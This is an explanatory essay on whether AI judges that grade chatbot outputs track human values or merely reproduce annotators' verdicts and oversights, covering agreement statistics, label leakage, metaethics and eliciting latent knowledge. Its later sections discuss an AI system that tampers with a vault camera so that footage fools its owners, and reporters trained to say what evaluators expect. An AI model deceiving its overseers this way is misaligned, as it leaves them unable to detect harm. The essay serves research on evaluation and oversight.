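# Can we verify that an AI judge tracks human values rather than merely agreeing with humans?

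## What would it mean for an AI judge to track human values?

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks, or passes and fails outputs, usually those of another AI system. It does work that people used to do, such as deciding which of a chatbot's answers are good, which are harmful and which of two is better. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another, whereas a model can grade thousands of answers in an hour. Developers usually justify relying on a judge by running it on examples that humans have already graded and checking that its verdicts mostly match theirs. The verdicts could match because the judge responds to what people care about, or because it predicts what graders write down, including their oversights.

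### What a judge receives and returns

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a medical chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The chatbot says it is. Its reply is clear and polite but dangerous, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A judge for this chatbot would receive the question, the reply, and instructions on what to assess.

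Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the general case as a function with four inputs and three outputs:

(result, explanation, feedback) = J(type, criteria, item, reference)

Here the item is the reply about ibuprofen. The type specifies whether the judge evaluates one item, a pair or a whole list. The criteria are the qualities it evaluates, such as safety or clarity. The reference is optional and might be a model answer or a pharmacist's note. The result is the verdict, and the judge may also give its reasons and suggest improvements.

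Verdicts come in several formats. A score places one reply on a scale, such as 2 out of 5 for safety. A pairwise choice picks the better of two replies, such as the ibuprofen reply and one that sends the patient to a pharmacist first. A rubric item is a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply mentions bleeding, and a developer can add up the answers to many items. The formats can give conflicting verdicts on the same replies. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score one output 5 and another 4 but not prefer the first when it compares them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

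The reference can change a verdict a great deal. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials, and in 3 when given a reference solution. Wrong answers misled it even on some problems it could solve on its own. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but even a highly skilled judge is limited if it sees only the text it is given. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, give the example of a claimed drug dosage. If the current prescribing information is neither in the supplied text nor in what the model learned during training, the judge must rely on its prior expectations. The survey describes a newer design in which the judge retrieves documents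 or runs checks before it decides.

### How judges came into use

The practice spread after the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. Their test, MT-Bench, had 80 questions with follow-ups. One asked for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 preferred the same answer as humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The researchers wanted to approximate human preference, so agreement with people was close to being the goal itself. Developers have since used AI judges for questions about harm, accuracy and safety, where a person's verdict can be wrong.

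Developers now use AI judges in three main ways. They compare systems by running two chatbots on the same questions and counting how often the judge favours each one. They train systems by using the judge's score as the reward, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. They also monitor systems already in service by having the judge read live outputs and flag or block the bad ones. If a judge wrongly approves the ibuprofen reply, a comparison gives a misleading ranking, training makes the chatbot more likely to repeat the advice, and monitoring lets the reply reach the patient.

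*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing whether language models have dangerous capabilities, relies on AI judges for its scores. *FUSE* reports that different judges agreed well about defence but markedly less about harm. It treats a check against human experts as a separate requirement, since several judges can agree and all be wrong. Researchers use AI judges in the social sciences as well as in computer science, as *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) notes in its guide for people who build them.

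### Reliability, validity and construct

Researchers who study whether AI judges work borrow terms from psychology, education and political science, which have long tried to measure things that can't be observed directly. The construct is what an instrument is supposed to measure, such as harmfulness or the quality of medical advice. Reliability is how consistent the instrument's results are under the same conditions. Validity is how well its scores support the ways people interpret and use them.

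A measurement can be reliable without being valid. A thermometer stuck at 37 °C gives the same reading every time but does not measure temperature. On a ward of healthy people it would still agree closely with a working thermometer, because their temperatures are near 37 °C, and only a patient with a fever would expose the fault. Even correct readings can be misinterpreted, for example if a doctor uses a working thermometer as a test for illness, since many sick people have no fever.

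*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links reliability to random error, which makes repeated measurements scatter, and validity to systematic error, which pushes them all in the same direction. Repeating a measurement can reveal the scatter but not a constant bias.

Some tests of judges address reliability alone. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes a first phase that uses no human verdicts. It checks whether a judge's estimates of quality stay stable when its prompt is reworded. It also estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects differences in quality rather than measurement error, and a share above 0.7 is conventionally considered acceptable. The stuck thermometer could not pass this test because its readings never vary. A thermometer that reads two degrees high for everybody would pass, and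 so might a judge that always rewards long answers. Only judges that pass the first phase go on to a second, which compares them with people.

Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the two answers were swapped rose from 65% to 77.5%. They warned that the more consistent judge might not be more accurate, and that the examples could introduce new biases. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes the general point that an instrument can be reliable without being valid, so high agreement among judges is not evidence that an evaluation is valid.

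Validity can fail before an AI judge reads any replies. Both papers by Chehbouni and colleagues adopt a scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier that divides measurement into four levels. Researchers start with a background concept, such as "good medical advice", and all its possible meanings. They then choose one definition, perhaps advice that exposes the patient to no avoidable harm. They turn that definition into a scoring procedure, which for an AI judge is mostly its written instructions, and use the procedure to produce scores. A mistake at any step means the judge measures something other than the intended concept.

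Fluency in summaries is a small example. SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings, defined fluency for its raters as well-written, grammatical sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later papers that tested AI judges against those ratings. One repeated the definition but added "disfluency", a word for a disorder of speech. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave no definition.

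*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a more serious case, in a study of AI systems working as a team. The study was meant to count falsehoods that a system asserted. Its judge in effect counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so a system that reported a teammate's mistake was penalized for hallucinating. The labels of three capable judges reproduced the error under the original scoring, so a better judge would not have helped. The error also affected one side of the study's comparison more than the other, so it biased the result, whereas random error would only have made it less precise.

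How to fix a flawed measure depends on whether it is unreliable or invalid. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a paper on measuring bias in language models, researchers whose measure is unreliable may be able to keep their theory of the construct and build a better instrument. If the measure is reliable but invalid, it may still be useful for measuring something else.

### Recorded verdicts, considered verdicts and the facts

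A judge of medical advice could match several things that people might call human values. One is the recorded verdict. An annotator, someone a developer pays to grade replies, spends forty seconds on the ibuprofen reply, finds it clear and friendly, and passes it. This verdict serves as a reference label when the developer compares a judge with it. Another is the considered verdict. With half an hour and a table of drug interactions, the same annotator would fail the reply. A third is the fact that the reply puts the patient at risk, which is true whatever the annotator thinks or would think.

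*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that recorded verdicts are the wrong target. An annotator who rates a reply for harmlessness is judging how well it meets a standard, not reporting what they would like for themselves, though developers often call such ratings preferences. The rating matters as evidence about that standard, and the evidence can be poor. If most annotators are insensitive to antisemitic tropes, for example, a system trained on their ratings will almost certainly do harm. Honest ratings can also measure the wrong thing. In a hypothetical case from the paper, most users say they would personally enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. Their answers are good evidence about enjoyment but weak evidence about whether such a model is acceptable, all things considered.

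*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion by considering six possible targets for an AI system: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, include preferences for things that harm the chooser and preferences shaped by hardship, as when people with few opportunities learn to want little. These objections rest on the distinction between facts and values. Studying what people choose or believe cannot alone establish what ought to happen, because people could be mistaken.

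Considered verdicts avoid many of these faults but have their own problems. Someone has to decide how much time, which information and what sort of reflection to allow, and Gabriel notes that correcting verdicts in this way requires more than observation. He also cites Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and reason soundly yet have any aim, including a cruel one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people hold preferences at several levels and over different spans of time, so it is unclear which level has authority, and that dealing with an AI system can itself change what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial answer where someone has merely learned more. Where a person's values have changed through drift or deliberate choice, the later preferences are not better informed than the earlier ones, so information gives no basis for choosing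 between them.

Philosophers have long asked whether anything lies beyond considered verdicts. According to dispositional theories of value, nothing does in the case of values. Michael Smith describes these theories as analysing value through our disposition to take a favourable attitude to something under suitable conditions (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989, *Dispositional Theories of Value*). David Lewis (1999, *Dispositional theories of value*) proposes that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis holds that we can still be wrong about value, since our present conditions may be far from ideal. He also admits he is uncomfortable that the theory comes close to implying that other things would have been values had we been disposed differently.

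Constructivists hold the related view that normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice (*Constructivism in metaethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017). These truths are meant to be independent of our actual judgments and still have authority over us. If either theory is right, a judge tracks human values when its verdicts agree with those that the right people would give under the right conditions. This definition leaves open who the right people are and which conditions are right, and anyone who assembles a panel to check a judge has to decide both.

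Moral realists think that the truth about value does not depend on our attitudes in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond. It is an objective fact that the diamond is made of carbon, and everyone could be wrong about it. Its value of $1,000 depends on us, and it would be worth more if everyone thought so. If moral facts are like the fact that the diamond is carbon, people could reflect under excellent conditions, agree completely and still be mistaken, and a judge that matched them would be mistaken too. Noncognitivists and error theorists deny that there are any moral facts for a judge to match. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgments do not aim at truth, while error theorists hold that they do but are never true.

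Much of a medical judge's work does not depend on which of these views is right, because whether ibuprofen endangers a patient on warfarin is a question of physiology. Careful people can get such questions wrong too. In the early 2000s, American paediatricians advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until the age of three, but a trial published in 2015 showed that feeding these infants peanuts early prevents most peanut allergies. A panel of specialists in 2005, with every available study and all the time it wanted, would have failed a reply that gave the right advice. Lewis could answer that the panel did not judge under ideal conditions because it lacked information. He and the realist disagree about cases that no missing fact would settle, such as how bluntly a chatbot should tell a frightened patient the odds of survival.

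The dispute affects what improving a panel achieves when checking a judge. On the dispositional view, the standard is what people would value under ideal conditions, so bringing the panel closer to those conditions brings its verdicts closer to the standard. A realist needs a further reason to think that reflection leads towards the truth. Ideal conditions are unattainable, so on both views real people's verdicts are only evidence of the standard. Gabriel concedes that, in practice, an AI system would have to align with some set of beliefs about value rather than with value itself. He proposes looking for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use when they are not choosing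 merely as a means to something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with the standards of its role, which everyone affected would help set. For a medical judge, that standard would be good medical advice, which annotators' ratings only partly reflect.

### Judge A and Judge B

Two judges could grade the medical chatbot by different standards. Judge A marks down replies that would harm the patient, while Judge B marks down replies that a hurried annotator would mark down. Both mark down a reply that tells someone with crushing chest pain to sleep on it, because the danger is obvious. Only Judge A marks down the ibuprofen reply. The judges agree wherever the annotator notices the harm, and training on the annotator's verdicts can produce either one.

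Suppose a developer tests both judges on 1,000 replies, 100 of them harmful. The hurried annotator catches 90 of the harmful replies and raises no false alarms. Judge B matches the annotator on all 1,000 replies, while Judge A matches on 990 and differs only on the ten harmful replies the annotator missed. If the annotator's recorded verdicts are the standard, Judge B is perfect and Judge A makes ten mistakes. But if the annotator had half an hour per reply and a table of drug interactions, they would change those ten labels to match Judge A's. Lewis and the realist would both prefer Judge A, since the annotator's original ten labels are neither what people would endorse on reflection nor true. If the developer collects only replies whose dangers are easy to see, both judges score 100%, much as the stuck thermometer would be right about nearly everyone on a ward of healthy people.

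## What does a high rate of agreement with people show?

Developers usually report how well a judge matches people as an agreement rate, the share of examples on which both give the same verdict. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered 13 studies that compared judges with experts, with agreement rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. A rate like 83% is hard to interpret on its own, because raters who had not read the replies would also match some of the time.

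### Correcting for chance

Suppose an annotator and a judge each pass 80% of a chatbot's replies and give the same verdict on 80% of them. If they handed out their verdicts at random, both would pass a reply 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree on 68% of replies by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the raters get beyond that level:

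kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is common. If 90% of the replies in a validation set are labeled good, a judge that passes every reply without reading it agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so the judge's kappa is 0.

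Kappa does not correct for mistakes in the human verdicts. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, Judge B has a kappa of 1. Judge A, which also fails the ten harmful replies that the hurried annotator missed, has a kappa of 0.94, so the worse judge still scores higher.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest comparison of this kind, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. The judges came from nine providers and included leading models available by April 2026. The study used three benchmarks, or standard test sets. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons in which people had voted for the better of two answers. JudgeBench supplied 350 items with objectively correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a "chosen" and a "rejected" response.

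On MT-Bench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge, 0.511, and an agreement rate of 84.9%. Across all 21 judges, the agreement rate was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Another part of this gap comes from the handling of ties. Norman and colleagues calculated the agreement rate only where the human voter had picked a winner, which leaves out ties. They put chance agreement at about one third, as for three equally common verdicts (A, B or tie), but an agreement rate of 84.9% would then give a kappa of 0.77, not the reported 0.511. Without ties there are only two verdicts, so chance agreement is about one half and kappa would be 0.70. The reported 0.511 makes sense if kappa was calculated with ties included. With chance agreement at one third,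 it corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons. On this reading, correcting for chance accounts for about 15 of the 34 points between the agreement rate and kappa, and including ties accounts for about 19.

The original MT-Bench results fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included, which gives kappas of about 0.70 and 0.49. For the first answer in each conversation, excluding ties reduced the number of votes from 1,343 to 859. The excluded votes include those where a person saw no clear winner and those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, so the 85% leaves out the harder cases. People also agreed with one another less often when ties were included, on 63% of comparisons rather than 81%, so on both measures GPT-4 agreed with people at least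 as often as they agreed with one another.

A judge's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, a change of 15 places, though the abstract gives the largest change as 14. Kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Some of the movement in rank is probably noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 on average and the study gives no confidence intervals for kappa.

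Noise is less likely to explain the results of three successive OpenAI models. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, while on MT-Bench the same models had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. The newer models were much better at recognising correct answers, but they agreed with MT-Bench's voters hardly any more than GPT-4o did. A developer who looked only at agreement with the voters would have missed the improvement. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the same models might score differently in normal use.

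Some judges in the study were highly repeatable but swayed by the order of the answers. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability on MT-Bench, the highest in the study, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. But its choices departed from an even split between the two positions by 19 percentage points, also the most of any judge. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed 37% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem to a lesser degree. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable than either, at 0.958, but had almost no position bias.

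Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for validating a judge before use:

- Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar chance-corrected figure, as the main result beside the agreement rate.
- Present each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
- Run the judge at least three times on the same items, without reusing stored answers.
- Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.
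- If repeatability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks would catch Qwen 3 8B. Only the fourth could catch Judge B, because a correctness label does not depend on what a hurried annotator noticed. That check works only for questions whose answers are already established.

### What the choice of statistic changes

Kappa also has a weakness, because when faults are rare it depends on a handful of replies, however large the validation set. If an annotator marks ten of 1,000 replies as faulty and a judge marks ten different ones, they agree on 98% of replies and kappa is −0.01. If one of the ten were the same, kappa would be 0.09, and if five were, it would be 0.49.

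*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that overstep their limits, found kappas near or below zero for several judges that mostly agreed with people. It attributes these low values largely to the scarcity of violations rather than to guessing. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omitted kappa because its validation sets were deliberately lopsided, and reported PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK sets chance agreement at one half whatever the mix of labels. This avoids kappa's instability on lopsided sets, but it also removes kappa's protection against a judge that passes everything, which would score 0.8 on a set that is 90% good.

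A low kappa also doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. Two error rates measure these directly: the false-pass rate is the share of bad outputs the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 examples, of which 83 were violations. The kappas below are calculated from the paper's counts.

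| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | 24% (20 of 83) | 43% (36 of 83) |
| False-alarm rate | 15% (133 of 917) | 8% (69 of 917) |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The lenient judge scores higher on agreement and kappa, although it misses nearly twice as many violations as the stricter judge. Balanced accuracy averages the share of violations caught and the share of good outputs passed, so the 83 violations count as much as the 917 other examples. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing judges that will compare AI systems. If one system commits violations 10 percentage points more often than another, the stricter judge will on average report a difference of about 6 points and the lenient judge about 5. In 100,000 simulated cases, choosing the judge by balanced accuracy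 identified the best one for ranking systems 75% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy.

They also object to kappa on principle, because it measures consistency between two raters, and correcting for chance is irrelevant when one rater's labels are the truth. This objection depends on the reference labels being true. Judge B's balanced accuracy is also perfect when the hurried annotator's labels are the reference.

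A judge's errors can fall almost entirely in one direction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. The answers were assembled from known parts, so the correct verdicts were certain. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge assessed 95% of the points correctly. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its mistakes were lenient. Zhu also calculated a common measure of internal consistency, which needs no human labels. It was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the error-free verdicts, because it mostly reflected how the answers had been constructed.

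Reporting many statistics can add little evidence. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that on yes-or-no verdicts, five popular measures of association, including the Pearson and Spearman correlations, always give the same number. Kappa adds information because it falls when the judge's pass rate differs from the human pass rate. But swapping the judge's numbers of false passes and false alarms would leave kappa unchanged, so Rao and Callison-Burch ask for the full table of counts.

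They also surveyed 24 papers and found that authors rarely explained how they treated ties, invalid outputs and refusals to judge. A medical judge might answer "cannot assess" to every question about drug interactions. If the developer drops those replies, the agreement rate covers only the easier questions that remain. If the developer counts them as fails, the rate no longer shows whether the judge found a fault or recognised that it didn't know. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting how often the judge abstained alongside any score.

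### Labels that a judge can match without judging

All these statistics compare a judge's verdicts with a set of labels. A judge can score well on any of them for the wrong reason if the labels correlate with some easily detected feature of the text.

The way a developer produces the examples can let a judge agree with the labels for the wrong reason. For example, a developer who needs 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful medical replies but has no time to read them might instruct a model to write both kinds, then label each reply by its instruction. If the model fills its safe replies with reasons to see a doctor, they will be longer than the harmful ones. A judge that passes long replies and fails short ones would then match most of the labels without considering harm, even if every label were correct.

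*A Judge Should Know What Changed* calls such labels "provenance-inherited", because they come from the origin of the text and not from an independent reading. The paper tests how much of several label sets simple predictors can reproduce from surface form. The predictors use the length of a response, counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and short character sequences. On a corpus of scientific claims with inherited labels, they picked the preferred text in 99.6% of pairs.

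They then examined five public label sets. On the four that contain pairs, the surface predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels; guessing would match 50%. The abstract gives this range for all five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses and has no paired result.

RewardBench shows how an attempt to remove a surface clue can fail. According to the audit, its designers tried to keep chosen responses from being longer than rejected ones, so that a preference for length would not help. But in the released set, always picking the shorter response was right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench came closest to chance, at 54.7%. Its designers wrote each pair at three levels of style, which made style a much weaker clue to the better answer.

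The highest figure, 67.4%, came from MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes and do not depend on how anyone generated the answers. This was contrary to the audit's expectation that human votes would be harder to predict from surface form. The audit suggests that its account of inherited labels may be incomplete, or that people's preferences on such questions may be largely for longer answers.

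Other evidence gives the second explanation some support. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that response length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings, among those it examined. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a preference for longer replies reproduces about 57% of human choices in two large collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. But longer answers often contain more useful information, so a voter can favour them without caring about length itself.

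The audit has limits. A sequence of five characters can contain a whole short word, so its predictors had some access to content. They also learned from part of each label set before predicting the rest, and did much worse when trained on one set and tested on another. A judge that has never seen a set's labels could not learn the same quirks from them. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched 79% to 85% of MT-Bench's votes, excluding ties, so they must have used more than these predictors did.

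But a judge may share people's surface preferences without any training on their labels. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, studied a test in which people watched a video and chose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. A simple predictor given only the descriptions' lengths and which AI systems had written them scored 65.8 out of 100. A judge trained on the task and given the video and sound scored 66.8. The predictor succeeded because people favoured some systems' descriptions over others', and each system had a recognisable style.

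In about a third of the pairs, people preferred the description from the system that usually lost. The trained judges did worse than random guessing on these pairs, siding with the usual winner in 63% to 80% of them. An untrained judge sided with the usual winner in 64%. Some of the judges' disagreements with people could be justified, because a system that usually wins may write better descriptions and each label came from a single person. Still, the overall scores provide no evidence that the judges checked the descriptions against the video.

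*A Judge Should Know What Changed* proposes measuring how much a label set can reveal before relying on it. Its measure, validation power, is the agreement among people minus the agreement reached by the best surface predictor, both corrected for chance. On MT-Bench, people agreed on 81% of comparisons without ties, a kappa of about 0.62. The surface predictor's kappa was 0.35, so validation power was roughly 0.27. If validation power is near zero, even perfect agreement with the labels is no evidence that a judge assesses the right quality. The paper recommends that developers publish the surface predictor's result beside the judge's, explain how they obtained each label, and test judges on edited cases.

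### What agreement does establish

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can use it to estimate how often a system would satisfy the people who supplied the labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the correction for a judge that marks answers correct or incorrect:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − false-pass rate)

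If a judge with a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10% passes 66% of a system's answers, the estimated true pass rate is (0.66 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10), or 60%. The developer needs people to label only a sample of the answers, and the judge can grade the rest.

The estimate holds only while the error rates stay the same, and they can change when a different model answers the same questions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 on biology questions from a standard test. One judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Its false-pass and false-alarm rates added up to 47% for Qwen's answers and 82% for Gemma's, where 100% would be no better than guessing. In the worst case, applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident result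 in favour of the less accurate one.

The rate of agreement also depends on the mix of examples. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in quality between the two models grew. A judge validated on pairs of very unequal models would look excellent but could do much worse at choosing between two similar versions of the same chatbot.

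Poor agreement can justify rejecting a judge. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer on JudgeBench only 66% of the time, when guessing would score about 50%. A developer who wants a judge of correctness can rule it out on that result, even though it ranked 5th on MT-Bench. A judge that approves the advice to sleep off crushing chest pain fails just as clearly. When the labels are less certain, the developer has to examine the disagreements before rejecting the judge, because the judge may be right, as Judge A was.

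## Can more human labels tell the two kinds of judge apart?

More labels from the hurried annotator would not help a developer tell whether a judge is more like Judge A or Judge B. They would only add to the mistakes counted against Judge A. Labels for replies that the annotator is certain to grade correctly would not help either, because both judges would match them all.

Judge A is an intended judge, meaning that its verdicts follow the quality it is supposed to measure, even where people would misjudge that quality. Judge B is an evaluation simulator, which predicts what its human evaluators would say, including their mistakes. Since 2021, AI safety researchers have studied whether training on human answers can guarantee an intended judge.

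### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about a vault. An AI system protects a diamond by operating the vault's machinery, while the owners watch through a camera. The system uses a model to predict what the camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for the owners to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the model must represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

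The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A "direct translator" reads information about the diamond from the prediction model's internal state and expresses the answer in human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Because the person is right in every training example, the two reporters give identical answers during training. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the owners most need the reporter.

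The direct translator corresponds to Judge A and the human simulator to Judge B. Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to factual questions with unambiguous answers, such as where the diamond is. The same difficulty arises for questions of value if the target is people's considered verdicts. A judge that predicts considered verdicts and one that predicts hasty verdicts will match the same labels wherever reflection would not change the verdict.

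### What each label is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a verdict should change a developer's opinion about which judge they have:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the verdict from an intended judge / probability of the verdict from an evaluation simulator)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Both kinds of judge are almost certain to fail the reply that tells someone with crushing chest pain to sleep on it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even after ten thousand such replies.

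The ibuprofen reply is more informative because the hurried annotator gets it wrong. Suppose that on cases like this an intended judge gives the right verdict 95% of the time and an evaluation simulator 5% of the time. Each right verdict then multiplies the odds that the judge is the intended one by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Three independent right verdicts multiply them by 19³, or 6,859. A developer who initially thought the simulator 100 times more likely would then think the intended judge about 69 times more likely. A wrong verdict divides the odds by 19, so it cancels one right verdict.

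This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Three replies about taking warfarin with three similar painkillers are almost a single case, since a judge that has learned one fact about warfarin would get them all right. The calculation also compares only two candidates. A judge might follow the facts about drugs but copy annotators' opinions about psychotherapy, and the three verdicts on drugs would not be evidence against this.

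The developer must also know that the annotator was wrong, which requires a more reliable source than the annotator. It could be a table of drug interactions, a laboratory measurement or the patient's later outcome. For code, it could be the result of running the program. A person who plants a fault also knows it is there, even if others would miss it.

### Better labellers and better simulators

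Christiano and colleagues first considered planting faults as a remedy. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people watching the camera, and then labels what really happened. In the medical case, a pharmacist could write replies with hidden dangers and label them for the developer. A judge that simulates the hurried annotator would do badly on these replies.

A reporter that simulates a more careful person could still match more careful labels. If people could think of a hundred ways to attack the vault's camera, the reporter could simulate an observer who checks for all hundred. It would match every label the operator supplied and fail only on attacks that no person could have devised. Giving people AI assistants to extend their knowledge would make the test harder again. But training might give the vault's model some knowledge far more easily than assisted research could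 give it to people, so a gap in knowledge could remain. People could also try to adopt the model's representation of the world, but it might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest held in early 2022, describes a related proposal. Developers would train a system on the verdicts of a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The system might instead learn to simulate an evaluator somewhat more careful than the last one in the series.

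Each improvement is still worth having. A judge that simulates a pharmacist with a table of interactions would fail the ibuprofen reply, and that would satisfy many developers. Its remaining errors would be the ones that pharmacists share, as American paediatricians once shared the mistaken advice about peanuts. Christiano and colleagues, however, are preparing for AI systems that know much more than any evaluator, so they reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one.

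### The theorems of Friedl and colleagues

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One of their examples is a system that learns to say whether a piece of code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. The system could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These two policies give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

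They draw the situation as a causal model, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. It has four main parts:

- the truth about whether the code is correct
- the system's answer
- the engineer's best guess
- the reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the guess and 0 otherwise

In the causal diagram, the truth can affect the reward only through the engineer, who may observe the truth directly or have to infer it from limited evidence.

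Goal-environment ambiguity occurs when the same behaviour is best under two different goals in every training situation. The goals "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" meet this condition whenever the engineer makes no mistakes in training.

Theorem 5.2 covers that case. It assumes that the engineer is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and that the training method does not favor one system over another when both perform perfectly in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof uses a system that gives the engineer's answer in every situation. Because the engineer is always right in training, this system gets a perfect training score, so the method may produce it. When there is a fault that the engineer would miss, the system gives the engineer's wrong answer.

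Theorem 5.1 reaches a stronger conclusion for training data that contain mistakes. If the engineer makes learnable mistakes, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, from what the system can observe, the best guess about the engineer's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer overlooks a recognisable kind of fault 60% of the time. The system is then most likely to earn the reward by answering "correct", even though that is false. If the engineer overlooks the fault only 40% of the time, the true answer is the most likely to earn the reward, and the mistakes act as noise.

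#### What follows for a judge

The code checker is an AI judge, so both theorems apply here directly. The hurried annotator reliably misses drug interactions, so a model can learn those mistakes. By Theorem 5.1, a judge that agrees with this annotator as often as possible must be Judge B. Training a more capable model on the same labels would make the problem worse, because the model would learn the annotator's oversights more accurately.

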